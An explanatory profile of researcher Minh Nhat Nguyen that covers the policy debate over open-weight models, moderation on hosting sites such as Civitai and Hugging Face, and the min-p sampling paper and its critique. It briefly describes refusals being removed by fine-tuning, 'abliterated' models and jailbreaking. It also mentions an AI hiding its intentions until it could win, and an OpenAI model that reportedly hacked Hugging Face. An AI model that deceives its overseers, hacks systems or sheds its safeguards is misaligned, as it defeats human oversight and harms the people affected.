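# Minh Nhat Nguyen on open-source language models and AI safety

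## Who Nguyen is, and the dispute over open-weight models

Minh Nhat Nguyen, who goes by "menhguin" online, is an independent researcher from Singapore. They have worked both with developers and hobbyists who use AI models that anyone can download, and with people who fear that advanced AI could do enormous harm. The two groups do not always trust each other, and they debate whether companies should keep publishing their most capable models for anyone to run and alter. By 2026, many of the largest technology companies and several governments had joined that debate.

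Nguyen came to AI from climate campaigning. Nguyen's profile on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money), describes an undergraduate in Singapore who co-founded the country's branch of Fridays For Future, the youth movement that grew out of Greta Thunberg's school strikes. By Nguyen's account, after arrests and a year of campaigning, Singapore adopted all of the group's demands: net zero emissions by 2050, an $80 carbon tax and fossil fuel divestment. It is hard to tell from outside how much of that the campaign caused. Nguyen also reports building a student forum with more than 300,000 active users. From September 2022 to April 2023, Nguyen was an intern at Nonlinear, a small nonprofit that works on AI risk. The first future plan listed on the profile is a "FridaysForFuture for AI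 Safety".

Nguyen's later work is closer to open models. Nguyen ran AI Hub, a site with about a million users where people shared AI voice models, and asked EA Forum readers to suggest safety projects to run on CivitAI, a much larger site for image models. On Hugging Face, where developers publish models and datasets, Nguyen's profile (menhguin) gives their interests as "AI Safety and funny memes" and lists three papers from 2024 and 2025, including the one that introduced min-p, a rule for choosing a language model's next word.

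The public record of Nguyen's opinions is small and mostly old, and consists of forum comments and the papers. The EA Forum lists two posts by Nguyen, an essay on social relationships from August 2022 and a thread of short notes that begins in October 2023. The comments on AI risk probably date from around the time of the Nonlinear internship. Nguyen's few comments on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk and reasoning, include technical notes on a small Google model.

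### What "open" means for a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. To train the model, the developer feeds in text, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Anyone with the trained weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. With a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on servers that the company controls, and users send requests and get answers back.

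"Open source" is a stricter term, although people often use it for any open-weight model. Nottingham, in *open-source / open-weight distinction*, quotes an international policy report that gives Llama, Mixtral and Hunyuan-Large as examples of open-weight models and keeps "open source" for models under an open source licence. On the strict view, developers must also publish the code and information about the training. People also dispute which licences count as open source. In September 2026 the analyst firm RedMonk (2026) described a licence that already governed 19 NVIDIA models, along with others from IBM and Poolside. Its approval as open source was still in doubt after more than 90 messages of argument. Open source licences also rely on copyright, and it is legally unsettled whether copyright covers weights at all.

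Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model, usually on a small set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes. Developers also use fine-tuning to build in safeguards, by training the model on dangerous requests paired with refusals until it refuses reliably. Companies add other safeguards on their own servers, such as filters that block certain requests or answers and monitoring that flags suspicious users, but a downloaded copy of the model comes without these.

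The refusals come with the download, but they don't hold up well. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an essay that circulated on the EA Forum, describes refusal training as a thin layer of behaviour on top of knowledge that stays in the weights. A user can remove the refusals and keep the knowledge by fine-tuning the model on examples in which it complies. Users also find prompts that get around the refusals of closed models, which is called jailbreaking, but the company can at least see the attempts and fix the vulnerability.

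### The case for release

Supporters of open weights have the larger coalition. In 2026 Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter in favour, according to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, but said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities". *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), by the computer scientist Yoav Artzi, complains that self-interest dominates all sides of the discussion. That is a good reason to consider the arguments separately from the people who make them.

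Research is the most practical of them. An outsider studying a closed model can only send it prompts and read the replies, and the company may change or withdraw the model during the project. A researcher who has the weights can examine the model's internal activity, alter parts of it, and repeat the experiment years later on the same model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models and takes their risks seriously, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation" in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. It also says they make the market less concentrated and allow wider red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

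The more serious argument is about power. If much of working life comes to depend on AI, the handful of companies that control access could raise prices, refuse to discuss a subject or cut off a customer. They could not take back a model that a user had already downloaded. Alexander, who does not campaign for open weights, describes the possible difference as "free yeomen vs. corporate serfs". Supporters add that criminals will get capable models whatever the law says, so honest people should have them for defence. This is more convincing for models that are already public than for the next generation, which criminals can't download unless someone publishes it. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so restraint by American companies alone would not keep the next generation off the internet.

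### The case against

No company can take back a downloaded copy, which makes the user independent but is also central to the case against release. When the developer of a closed model learns that people are using it to plan attacks, it can ban the accounts, add a filter or shut the model down. With open weights it can do none of this. The policy report *Beyond the Binary (2026)* says that developers cannot recall a release, users can bypass the safeguards, and current governance frameworks offer no good solution.

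Releasing a model's weights also makes its use difficult to monitor. In a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the MIT researcher Stephen Casper says that offenders who generate sexual abuse images of children favour open models. They can run these models offline on their own devices, where almost no one can moderate the content or detect the crime. This harm is already happening, so the case against release does not rest only on forecasts about bioweapons.

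Users can change an open-weight model after its release, so a developer's finding that it refuses every dangerous request is weak evidence of how it will behave after a weekend of fine-tuning. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed testing standards for open-weight models and checked them against the 37 model families that developers released from 2025 through April 2026. One family met all of the standards, and most met none. Most of the models came out before the standards were proposed, so the result measures how far practice is from the proposal, not how many developers broke a rule. Governments have not made up for this lack of testing. In the United States, *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reported that the Trump administration's new voluntary safety review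 apparently leaves out open-weight models.

Much of the technical work does not take either side. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), who include people from Hugging Face, the Center for AI Safety and the UK AI Security Institute, set out 16 unsolved problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The problems cover training data, training algorithms, evaluation, deployment, and tracking models once they spread. If refusals are only a thin layer, one remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that a fine-tuner has less knowledge to uncover. The group describes the field as nascent and argues that developers need to be open about their research, methods and evaluations as well as their weights.

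### Whether to wait for a disaster

Alexander concedes most of the danger of open weights but declines to campaign against them. He treats two risks separately, one of which is loss of control, where an AI system acts against people on its own. He notes that nobody yet knows how to align AI (to make it reliably do what people intend), so hobbyists are not undoing a solution that the large companies already have. If the companies do find one, he expects their closed models to stay about six months ahead of the best open ones, which would leave time to prepare.

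The other risk is misuse by people, and Alexander's argument here is political. Governments hate to pay for protection against a disaster that hasn't happened, but they react very strongly once it has. Alexander concludes that campaigners should save their effort for dangers where the first disaster would leave no time to react. An AI takeover is one of these, because a capable system would hide its intentions until it could win. Hacking with open models would do some billions of dollars of damage, and then governments would panic and ban the models. Alexander extends this argument to bioterrorism, with less confidence. The median death toll in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents outside state programmes is zero, and AI should make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would serve as a warning.

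He himself points out the main weakness, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no attempt between the twofold and thousandfold stages.

A second and arguably worse weakness is that released models can't be recalled. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave existing copies in circulation. Waiting is safe only if the models available by then are dangerous enough to cause alarm but too weak to cause a catastrophe, even after determined people have fine-tuned them. The six-month lead matters here too, and it may not last. Artzi, writing in July 2026, mentions two events that had intensified the debate. An OpenAI model had hacked Hugging Face, and open models had taken what looked like a major step toward closing the gap with closed models.

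*Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered system in which a model's degree of openness depends on a rigorous risk assessment. This would avoid both a blanket ban and relying on the right kind of warning. But the system requires tests that account for modification, and figures from Paskov and colleagues suggest that very few developers run them.

### Nguyen on AI risk and how to talk about it

In general comments on AI risk from an earlier stage of this debate, Nguyen discussed forecasts, public messages and campaigning but did not mention model weights.

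One of them is a reply to a journalist who had interviewed economists about AI and white-collar work. An economist had said that AI researchers who predict a social revolution suffer from "excitement bias", and Nguyen agreed: "The closer someone works with AI, the more likely they are to overestimate it." Nguyen thought their own peers in AI safety overestimated both the rate of progress and how soon advanced AI would arrive. But they also thought that people in general, including those who work in AI, lean towards the status quo because they have spent most of their lives in a world without AI. Given the choice of errors, Nguyen preferred to overestimate "when playing Russian Roulette with humanity's future". The reasoning is that someone who prepares too early wastes some effort, while someone who prepares too late may not get a second chance. This argument does not depend on whether the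 researchers were too excited. Nguyen's judgement that they were dates from when ChatGPT was new, so it is weak evidence of what Nguyen thinks of AI progress in 2026.

In another comment, Nguyen replied to a university club organiser who wanted a less strange way to advertise AI safety. Nguyen suggested using simple language that people readily agree with, and leaving until later any ideas they already have misconceptions about. The pitch had three steps: AI is getting a lot of power and influence, large companies are spending billions to make it more capable, and nobody knows how to ensure that it respects human values and does no great harm. Nguyen saved superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for later because, in their experience, people who hear about it first become defensive and argue over whether AI will be smarter than they are. Nguyen conceded that the pitch understates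 the danger. The organiser had already raised another problem, that people who join because of a mild pitch may end up in conflict with colleagues who joined because they fear extinction. Nguyen's evidence is their own conversations with laypeople, which is reasonable support for a club poster but weak support for a national campaign.

Nguyen was much more insistent about campaigning. In the thread *How to make climate activists care for other existential risks*, a new activist asked whether approaching climate campaigners about other dangers would backfire. Nguyen replied that they had almost the same plan, but meant to start with the opponents of AI who were gaining attention after Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT. The mention of ChatGPT dates the comment to late 2022 at the earliest. Nguyen had also worried about their reputation, and had asked people in AI governance at effective altruism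 conferences about the idea. Those people were open to it, even excited, but wary of supporting it in public. Nguyen attributed this to pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each believes the others don't.

Nguyen also argued that people undervalue demonstrations. Campaigns usually begin with friendly events and meetings with officials, and Nguyen guessed that about 90% of those who start this way resist moving on to protest even when it makes sense. Nguyen gave the example of Thunberg, whose strike would have looked like a mistake to most climate advocates in 2018. One commenter in the thread warned that climate activists might take the message to mean they hadn't thought hard enough.

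In a separate comment, Nguyen argues more generally that activism never looks like a good use of time, because it takes hours, brings no obvious career benefit and seems to risk one's reputation. Nguyen adds that activism is almost always either controversial or unnecessary, since a cause that everyone supports doesn't need activists, and that when a campaign succeeds, people come to see its ideas as obvious and forget the work behind them. This is a fair answer to anyone who dismisses a cause because it is unpopular, but it doesn't help predict which unpopular causes will succeed, because the ones that fail also start out unpopular.

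Alexander argues for leaving open weights alone on the assumption that a campaign uses up goodwill, and that people worried about AI should save theirs for cases where only a campaign will work. Nguyen's comments on campaigning in general lean the other way, suggesting that support often already exists and that people hold back because they misjudge one another.

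## Safety measures on sites that host open models

Nguyen's most concrete proposal about open models is in the EA Forum post about Civitai, a site where users share original and modified models. The post is undated but belongs to the thread Nguyen started in October 2023.

At the time, Nguyen owned AI Hub and was discussing a merger or looser integration with Civitai, which they described as the seventh most visited AI website, with 27 million monthly users. Civitai mostly hosted versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, and Nguyen was helping it add cloned voices. Nguyen expected to get "a lot of autonomy over distribution" for voice models and possibly for text models. Civitai's founders had told Nguyen that they were looking into content moderation and were open to working with AI safety companies.

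Nguyen thought Civitai had so much influence among open-source users that its policies could significantly affect the safety of open models, including those that people run on their own computers. They were exploring frameworks and tools for moderating content and models, as well as data collection and tests that would help alignment research. Nguyen was 80% confident of deploying something within about three months. They also saw a 40% chance of proposing ideas unrelated to images to GitHub, Hugging Face or similar companies, but that estimate didn't cover whether any company would adopt them.

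The post has no replies, and there is no public sign that a merger or a safety project followed. AI Hub's undated about page lists "Menhguin" as one of several administrators and as an AI safety researcher who has contributed since the founding. It puts the community at more than 500,000 people and 25,000 voice models, and does not mention Civitai.

A Discord server called AI Hub, where people shared voice models, also had more than 500,000 members when it went offline in October 2023. It may well have been the same community, but Vice's *Inside the Discord* gives the creator's pseudonym as Snoop Dogg, and TorrentFreak's *Popular “AI Hub” Discord Taken Down Following Copyright Complaints* does not name Nguyen. Whoever owned it, the server is an example of how a site that hosts voice models can be taken down after copyright complaints.

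### What a hosting site can control

A hosting site has the most control before a file becomes public. It can hold each upload for checks, but a model file contains only weights, with no pictures or recordings to review, so a moderator has to rely on the uploader's description and samples or run the model and see what it produces.

The site can also compute a hash, a short string that depends on every byte of the file, and compare it with the hashes of models it has already removed. Civitai identifies its models by SHA-256, a standard hash. Hash matching is fast and almost never flags the wrong file, but changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, so the check only detects exact copies.

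Once a model is public, the site can label it, stop its creator from earning money or make it harder to find. In early 2025, Civitai did the last two to content showing real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. These steps mostly affect people who were only browsing, since anyone with the link can still get the file. Deleting the model is a stronger measure, but it doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. In an article about its moderation, Civitai wrote that every system makes mistakes and that what matters is how fast a site can fix them. That is reasonable for an offensive picture in a feed, but a model that was public for one afternoon may already be on hundreds of hard drives.

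Some hosting sites also run the models for their users, which gives them much more control because prompts and results pass through their servers. On the day journalists published an investigation of Civitai, the site's image generator began to block prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. The filter did not cover downloaded models, and a list of celebrity names would not protect someone who isn't famous.

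Hugging Face has left much of this control unused. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by the European nonprofit AI Forensics on image-editing tools that run in Hugging Face's cloud. The researchers gave each tool the same plain six-word request to make a woman topless, and seven of the nine most popular tools complied. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Only 3% of the tools the group audited had any moderation. Users had not downloaded these tools, so the usual defence of open-weight hosting, that nobody can control a downloaded file, doesn't apply.

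### A cloned voice, from upload to misuse

Suppose someone wants to clone the voice of a schoolteacher who has posted hours of lessons online. They cut the recordings into clean clips and train a voice-conversion model, which reproduces one person's speech or singing in another person's voice. Hobbyists could already do this sort of thing in 2023. AI Hub's members had shared ready-made code and instructions, and Vice's reporters could follow them to make a song in a star's voice within a few minutes.

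A hosting site has its best chance to intervene when someone uploads a model. It could ask whose voice the model imitates and reject the file if the uploader can't prove that person consented. Kits.AI, a voice platform that launched in July 2023, works directly with artists to license their voices, according to Sound On Sound. Consent is harder to check on a site that accepts files from anyone, since an uploader can claim that the voice is their own or invented. The site could run the model on a test clip and compare the output with a library of known voices. That would probably catch a clone of Rihanna, whose voice was among those on the AI Hub server, but not a clone of the teacher, because the teacher's voice won't be in the library.

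The model goes up under a dull name, and the teacher, who doesn't know about it, doesn't complain. Within a week, fifty people have downloaded it. One of them phones the teacher's parents and asks for money in the teacher's voice. The voice conversion runs on the caller's own computer, so the hosting site has no record of the call, and the parents can't tell which model produced the voice or where it came from.

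If the teacher eventually finds the model, the site can delete it, ban the uploader and give a court whatever it knows about the account. The RIAA, which represents American music companies, obtained a subpoena for the identities of AI Hub members who had allegedly shared copyrighted material, though TorrentFreak could not establish whether the material included voice models. But the uploader may not be the caller, and may have used a throwaway account. Download records, if the site keeps them, would at best narrow the search for the caller to fifty accounts.

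The other copies would also survive. After the AI Hub server disappeared, AI Search's *Where To Find AI Voice Models for Free* said that all of its voice models were available elsewhere, starting with Hugging Face. "All" may be an exaggeration, but users clearly had other places to go. Legal pressure had not stopped the server from growing. It had just over 80,000 members when the RIAA asked Discord to close it, and more than six times as many when it went down.

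### Civitai's ban on real people

In May 2025 Civitai stopped trying to separate acceptable likenesses of real people from harmful ones. Its *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image based on a real person, whether famous or private, even if the content was innocent. The ban included fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character looks like Harrison Ford.

The immediate pressure came from payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that Civitai was about to lose credit card payments on May 23, leaving users unable to buy the site's currency for generating images. Civitai told users that specialist payment firms required the ban as a condition of further talks, and that it had to finish the removals that week. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which had just become US law. In July a rival site,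 Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

Under a total ban, moderators do not have to decide whether a picture is satire or abuse, although they still have to recognise that it shows a real person. But the ban also prevents harmless uses. Two of the deleted models, for example, were of Vladimir Putin, whom people might reasonably want to mock. Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which could allow some likeness models to return.

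Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to significantly hamper the makers of nonconsensual pornography, at least for a while. But Civitai had given uploaders a short period before it removed their files, and users on Discord were already organising to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the deleted models were on Hugging Face by July 2025. The uploaders had given them names like "Test model" so that searches for a celebrity would not find them. A separate website matched each model's old name, link or hash to its new location, and some users shared software for moving models across in batches. Hugging Face did not respond to the reporter's questions. Its rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but did not explicitly prohibit models of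 real people.

The ban still helped. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, collected data from Civitai and found that it had deleted at least 50,000 likeness models. The copies on Hugging Face were therefore about a tenth of the total, though there were probably more elsewhere and the archivists were still working. Before the ban, anyone could find a model by typing an actress's name into Civitai's search box, but afterwards they had to know that the archive existed. Each new fake image can hurt someone, so deterring casual users matters a lot even if committed ones continue.

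Wagner and Cetinic's work also shows the value of the data collection Nguyen had in mind. Civitai's chief executive, Justin Maier, had argued that less than 20% of the site's content was "PG-13 or above". The researchers found that people mainly used the site for pornography. They had to work this out without inside access, whereas a partner with the access Nguyen proposed might have learned it sooner and in more detail.

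### The EU ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. An EU ban on them began to apply on December 2, 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the legal text, which prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A second clause bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers need adequate safeguards before they can put a system on the EU market, and *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples.

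The ban includes audio, but only sexual audio. The fake call from the schoolteacher would be a matter for fraud law.

The ban's effect on hosting sites is less clear. It applies to AI systems, and a bare file of weights may not count as one until someone adds the software to run it. Stan reports that AI Forensics argues the ban will miss the point, since the tools that undress people don't have to be apps. The tools the group tested on Hugging Face run online and take requests from anyone, so they resemble the systems the law describes much more than a downloadable file does.

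Some researchers want the law to cover more. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of eight of the women were still online. Another 22 members appeared on "gateway" sites, which put a link to a nudification tool next to a named person's biography or portrait. The researchers want the ban to cover these sites and the misuse of open-weight models. They also want app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars to be required to check whom they serve, because the EU's strictest rules apply to the largest platforms while most of the harm is on small sites, often offshore.

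*EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU on December 3, though one day is too short a time to judge a law. The proposal to involve payment providers looks promising after what happened at Civitai, since an offshore site can ignore a regulator more easily than it can operate without income. The proposal would do less about volunteers who share models for free.

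### Language models

Nguyen's post was mainly about images and voices, but it also invited proposals for language models, because part of Nguyen's task was to take Civitai beyond images. Hosting sites face a similar problem with language models. Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe* describes thousands of "uncensored" or "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, copies of advanced models with safeguards deliberately removed. Hugging Face could easily find the ones that advertise this in their names. If it deleted them, their uploaders would presumably choose less revealing names, as Civitai's users did.

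Civitai's partial success would also help much less against the most serious risks. Having fewer casual users reduces the number of fake nudes, but with a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, the danger comes from the most determined user, who would take the trouble to find the archive. A hosting site can do little about that person, so the developer's decision to release the weights matters more. Nguyen is not known to have said publicly whether developers should release the weights of powerful models.

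## Min-p sampling and the dispute over its evidence

Nguyen's most prominent paper is about min-p, a rule for how a language model picks each next word. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can change how it picks words without retraining it, while users of a closed model can usually adjust only the settings that the company offers. Hobbyists were already using min-p before the paper won a high honour at a leading machine learning conference. Three Stanford researchers then reviewed the paper's evidence and concluded that it did not show min-p to be better than older rules.

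### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Always picking the most likely token tends to produce repetitive, generic text, so most software uses sampling, which means drawing tokens at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often.

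Temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one widens the differences and a higher one narrows them. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "reflection, and dispersion of". At temperature 1, "light" has a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" has 1.3%. At temperature 3, which means taking cube roots, "light" drops to 34.4% and "sunlight" rises to 8.1%.

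The six most likely tokens' combined share of the probability falls from 99.9% to about 54%. The rest goes to the thousands of other tokens in the vocabulary, most of which make no sense in that sentence. Each of them is still unlikely, but together they would come up nearly half the time. A story takes hundreds of draws, so text generated at high temperatures turns into gibberish.

The usual remedy is to discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability and keeps them from the top down until their probabilities add up to a set share, often 90%. In the rainbow sentence at temperature 1, "light" passes 90% by itself, so top-p keeps only that token. At temperature 3, it takes many more tokens to reach 90%, including many implausible ones, and "light" ends up with only a 38.2% chance of being drawn.

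### The min-p rule

Min-p compares each token's probability with that of the most likely token, p_max. The user chooses a fraction, p_base, usually between 0.05 and 0.1, and the software keeps every token whose probability is at least p_base × p_max. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1.

With p_base at 0.1, the cutoff in the rainbow sentence at temperature 3 is a tenth of the 34.4% probability of "light", or 3.44%. Min-p keeps "sunlight", at 8.1%, and removes "water", which is just below the cutoff at 3.4%. The two remaining words total 42.5%, so rescaling raises "light" to 80.9% and "sunlight" to 19.1%.

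The cutoff is lower when many continuations are plausible. The paper's other example is a fantasy scene that stops at "The battle that ensued". The most likely next token, "was", has a probability of 11.9% at temperature 3, so the cutoff is about 1.2%. "Lasted", "left", "would" and "seemed" all remain available for sampling.

The software can apply the temperature before or after the cut, and the order matters. If it cuts first, at temperature 1, both min-p and top-p leave only "light" in the rainbow sentence, and raising the temperature afterward cannot bring the other tokens back. This makes the two rules much harder to tell apart, which later caused problems for the paper's human study.

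### From hobbyists to a conference talk

According to an early version of the paper, by June 2024 users of open-source software were recommending min-p with temperatures of 2 to 5 for roleplay and creative writing. Nguyen and colleagues credit Romain Dal Maso with the original version of the rainbow and battle examples. They also cite a comparison of samplers for creative writing that Ilya Gusev posted on a Reddit forum for people who run models at home. Nguyen, Clement Neo and Andrew Baker share equal credit for the paper, which lists Nguyen and Neo under Apart Research and Baker with no institution.

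The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) chose *Turning Up the Heat* for an oral presentation in 2025. The paper had the 18th-highest review score of that year's submissions.

The headline results come from Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

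| Temperature | GPQA, top-p | GPQA, min-p | GSM8K, top-p | GSM8K, min-p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 29.02 | 29.18 | 36.09 | 35.18 |
| 1.0 | 25.00 | 25.89 | 27.67 | 30.86 |
| 1.5 | 24.78 | 28.13 | 0.68 | 18.42 |
| 2.0 | 6.47 | 26.34 | 0.00 | 6.21 |
| 3.0 | 0.46 | 24.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rules score nearly the same at temperature 0.7, and min-p scores far higher on GPQA at temperature 2. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Min-p's 26.34% is close to that, and Mistral 7B does little better at any temperature. Top-p's 6.47% is well below guessing, presumably because its output is often too garbled to contain a valid answer. The result is good evidence that min-p keeps text readable at high temperatures, but it is weak evidence about reasoning.

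The maths scores have a similar problem. Min-p is well ahead at temperature 1.5, with 18.42%, but the same model scores 39.35% when it always picks the most likely token. Someone who wants correct answers therefore has no reason to raise the temperature. Any benefit from high temperatures would have to be in creative writing.

The min-p paper acknowledges that its experiments mainly used Mistral and Llama 3 models, that the results depend on the choice of p_base, and that nobody has a good theory of why min-p works better at high temperatures. It also lists red teaming among the method's uses, since varied outputs help testers find a model's vulnerabilities. The same variety would presumably help someone trying to get past a model's refusals.

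### The human study

The critique grew out of a Stanford student's failed three-month attempt to improve on min-p. He came to think that he could make almost any sampler look best by choosing which results to present. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then re-examined all of the evidence for min-p in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, beginning with the human ratings.

Nguyen's team had paid people to read short stories by Llama 3 70B and score them from 1 to 10 for quality and for diversity. Of 70 participants, 54 passed the attention checks. The stories were generated at three temperatures, each with a "low diversity" and a "high diversity" setting. The paper reported that min-p "consistently scored higher than top-p sampling across all settings".

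The participants had also rated basic sampling, which draws from all the tokens. These scores made up a third of the data, but the version the reviewers read omitted them without acknowledgement. Nguyen publicly confirmed that the data included them, and the authors added them to the results table in the final conference version. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the conclusions and the description of the method stayed the same.

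By then the reviewers had finished. The authors posted a comment on OpenReview, the site that hosts ICLR's reviews, acknowledging some of the changes. Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, applauds them for updating their work but calls the comment misleading and incomplete.

The statistics were also a problem because the authors had pooled the scores from every setting into a single test. Such a test can show that min-p was better on average, but not that it was better "across all settings". The pool also included a low-diversity setting in which top-p kept only 10% of the probability, which often leaves a single token, so top-p's stories had little chance to differ from one another. Nguyen told the critics to focus on the high-diversity settings and said the low-diversity ones "were quite experimental".

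Schaeffer and colleagues did so, running 12 tests that compared min-p with basic sampling and with top-p, for quality and for diversity, at each of the three temperatures. Min-p came out ahead in 5 of the 12 tests at the 0.05 significance level and in 2 at the stricter 0.01 level. Running a dozen tests makes a fluke more likely, so they also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. After the correction, min-p was ahead in 1 test at the 0.05 level and in none at the 0.01 level.

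These counts can look inconsistent across texts because they are reported at different significance levels. The 2025 blog post gives only the results at 0.01, which are 2 before correction and 0 after. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (2026) gives 5 of 12 before correction, without stating that this is the count at 0.05, and then 1 at 0.05 and 0 at 0.01 after correction.

The critics are right that "consistently" was unjustified, but their tests don't show that the samplers are equally good. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, and a study with about fifty participants can easily miss a small advantage. Every participant also read the same stories, so some of the difference may come from which stories the software happened to produce.

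The paper said that participants frequently found stories written with min-p more coherent and creative. The critics sorted the participants' written comments by hand and found that more people preferred basic sampling than preferred min-p, and that min-p was only slightly ahead of top-p.

### The second human study

The authors replied mainly by running a new study. They had found that the software used in the first one, Hugging Face's Transformers library, applied the temperature after the cut, which weakened both min-p and top-p. They also thought the readers had been too forgiving. Readers had given 7 or 8 out of 10 to a passage from basic sampling at temperature 3 that included the words "water cascader down massive cavern".

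For the new study, they switched to vLLM, which applies the temperature first. They recruited people experienced in judging AI output, gave them 45 minutes instead of 30, and told them to penalise incoherence. They also replaced top-p's 10% setting with the usual 90%.

This time min-p scored far higher than the other methods at high temperatures. At temperature 3, with the stricter settings, it scored 5.80 for quality, against 1.23 for top-p and 1.03 for basic sampling. At temperature 2, with the looser settings, it scored 6.03, against 1.37 for top-p. Nguyen and colleagues take these results as confirmation that min-p stays coherent where the other methods fail, and the data support them on that point.

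The critics reply that a writer can use a lower temperature. At temperature 1, basic sampling scored 7.43 for quality and min-p scored 7.57, a gap well within the margin of error. Min-p's large advantages all occur at higher temperatures, where its stories are worse than those it produces at lower temperatures.

More varied stories might still make a high temperature worth some loss of quality. Min-p's diversity score of 7.80 at temperature 2, the highest in the study, is the one figure in the paper's table that suggests such a gain. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the min-p team's own posted data give 5.80, which would be lower than min-p's score at temperature 1. The November 2025 version of the paper still has 7.80, although it thanks Schaeffer and Kazdan. The diversity scores are also hard to interpret because readers in the new study saw one long story per setting, instead of the three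 short ones used in the first, and so could not compare several stories from the same sampler.

### Equal tuning

Trying more settings for a sampler gives it more chances of a lucky high score, so Schaeffer and colleagues gave each sampler the same number of tries. They ran GSM8K on nine open-weight models, each in a base and a fine-tuned version, with four samplers, 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and six settings for every sampler that had any. For each sampler, they then recorded the best score from a random handful of settings, repeated this 150 times, and averaged the best scores. Including a later rerun, the work took about 6,000 hours on A100 chips.

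With equal tuning, most of the differences disappeared. The choice of sampler hardly mattered for 15 of the 18 model versions, and top-p did better for the other three.

The authors replied that the critics had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied it from the authors' public notebook, which the authors then clarified. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher on two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2.

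The sweep is strong evidence against the paper's claim of "superior performance across benchmarks and temperatures". It is much less informative about creative writing, because each sampler's best maths score tends to come at a low temperature, where the samplers behave almost identically, and variety earns no credit on a problem with one right answer. The critics tested only GSM8K, because of their computing budget, and say more research is needed to establish whether all samplers perform about the same.

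The tuning was also uneven in the paper's creative writing test, which GPT-4 Turbo judged. By the critics' count, the paper tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for basic sampling. They also found that one table reported the higher of two win rates for min-p, 52.01%, and the lower of two for top-p, 50.07%. With the other two rates, 50.14% for min-p and 50.43% for top-p, top-p would have been ahead. But the margin of error is nearly four percentage points, so neither pair shows a real difference. The latest version of the paper lists results for all settings, with margins of error.

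### The adoption figures

According to the version sent to reviewers, more than 54,000 repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, used min-p, and together they had 1.1 million stars, which are roughly bookmarks. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair, who oversaw the reviews, praised this adoption.

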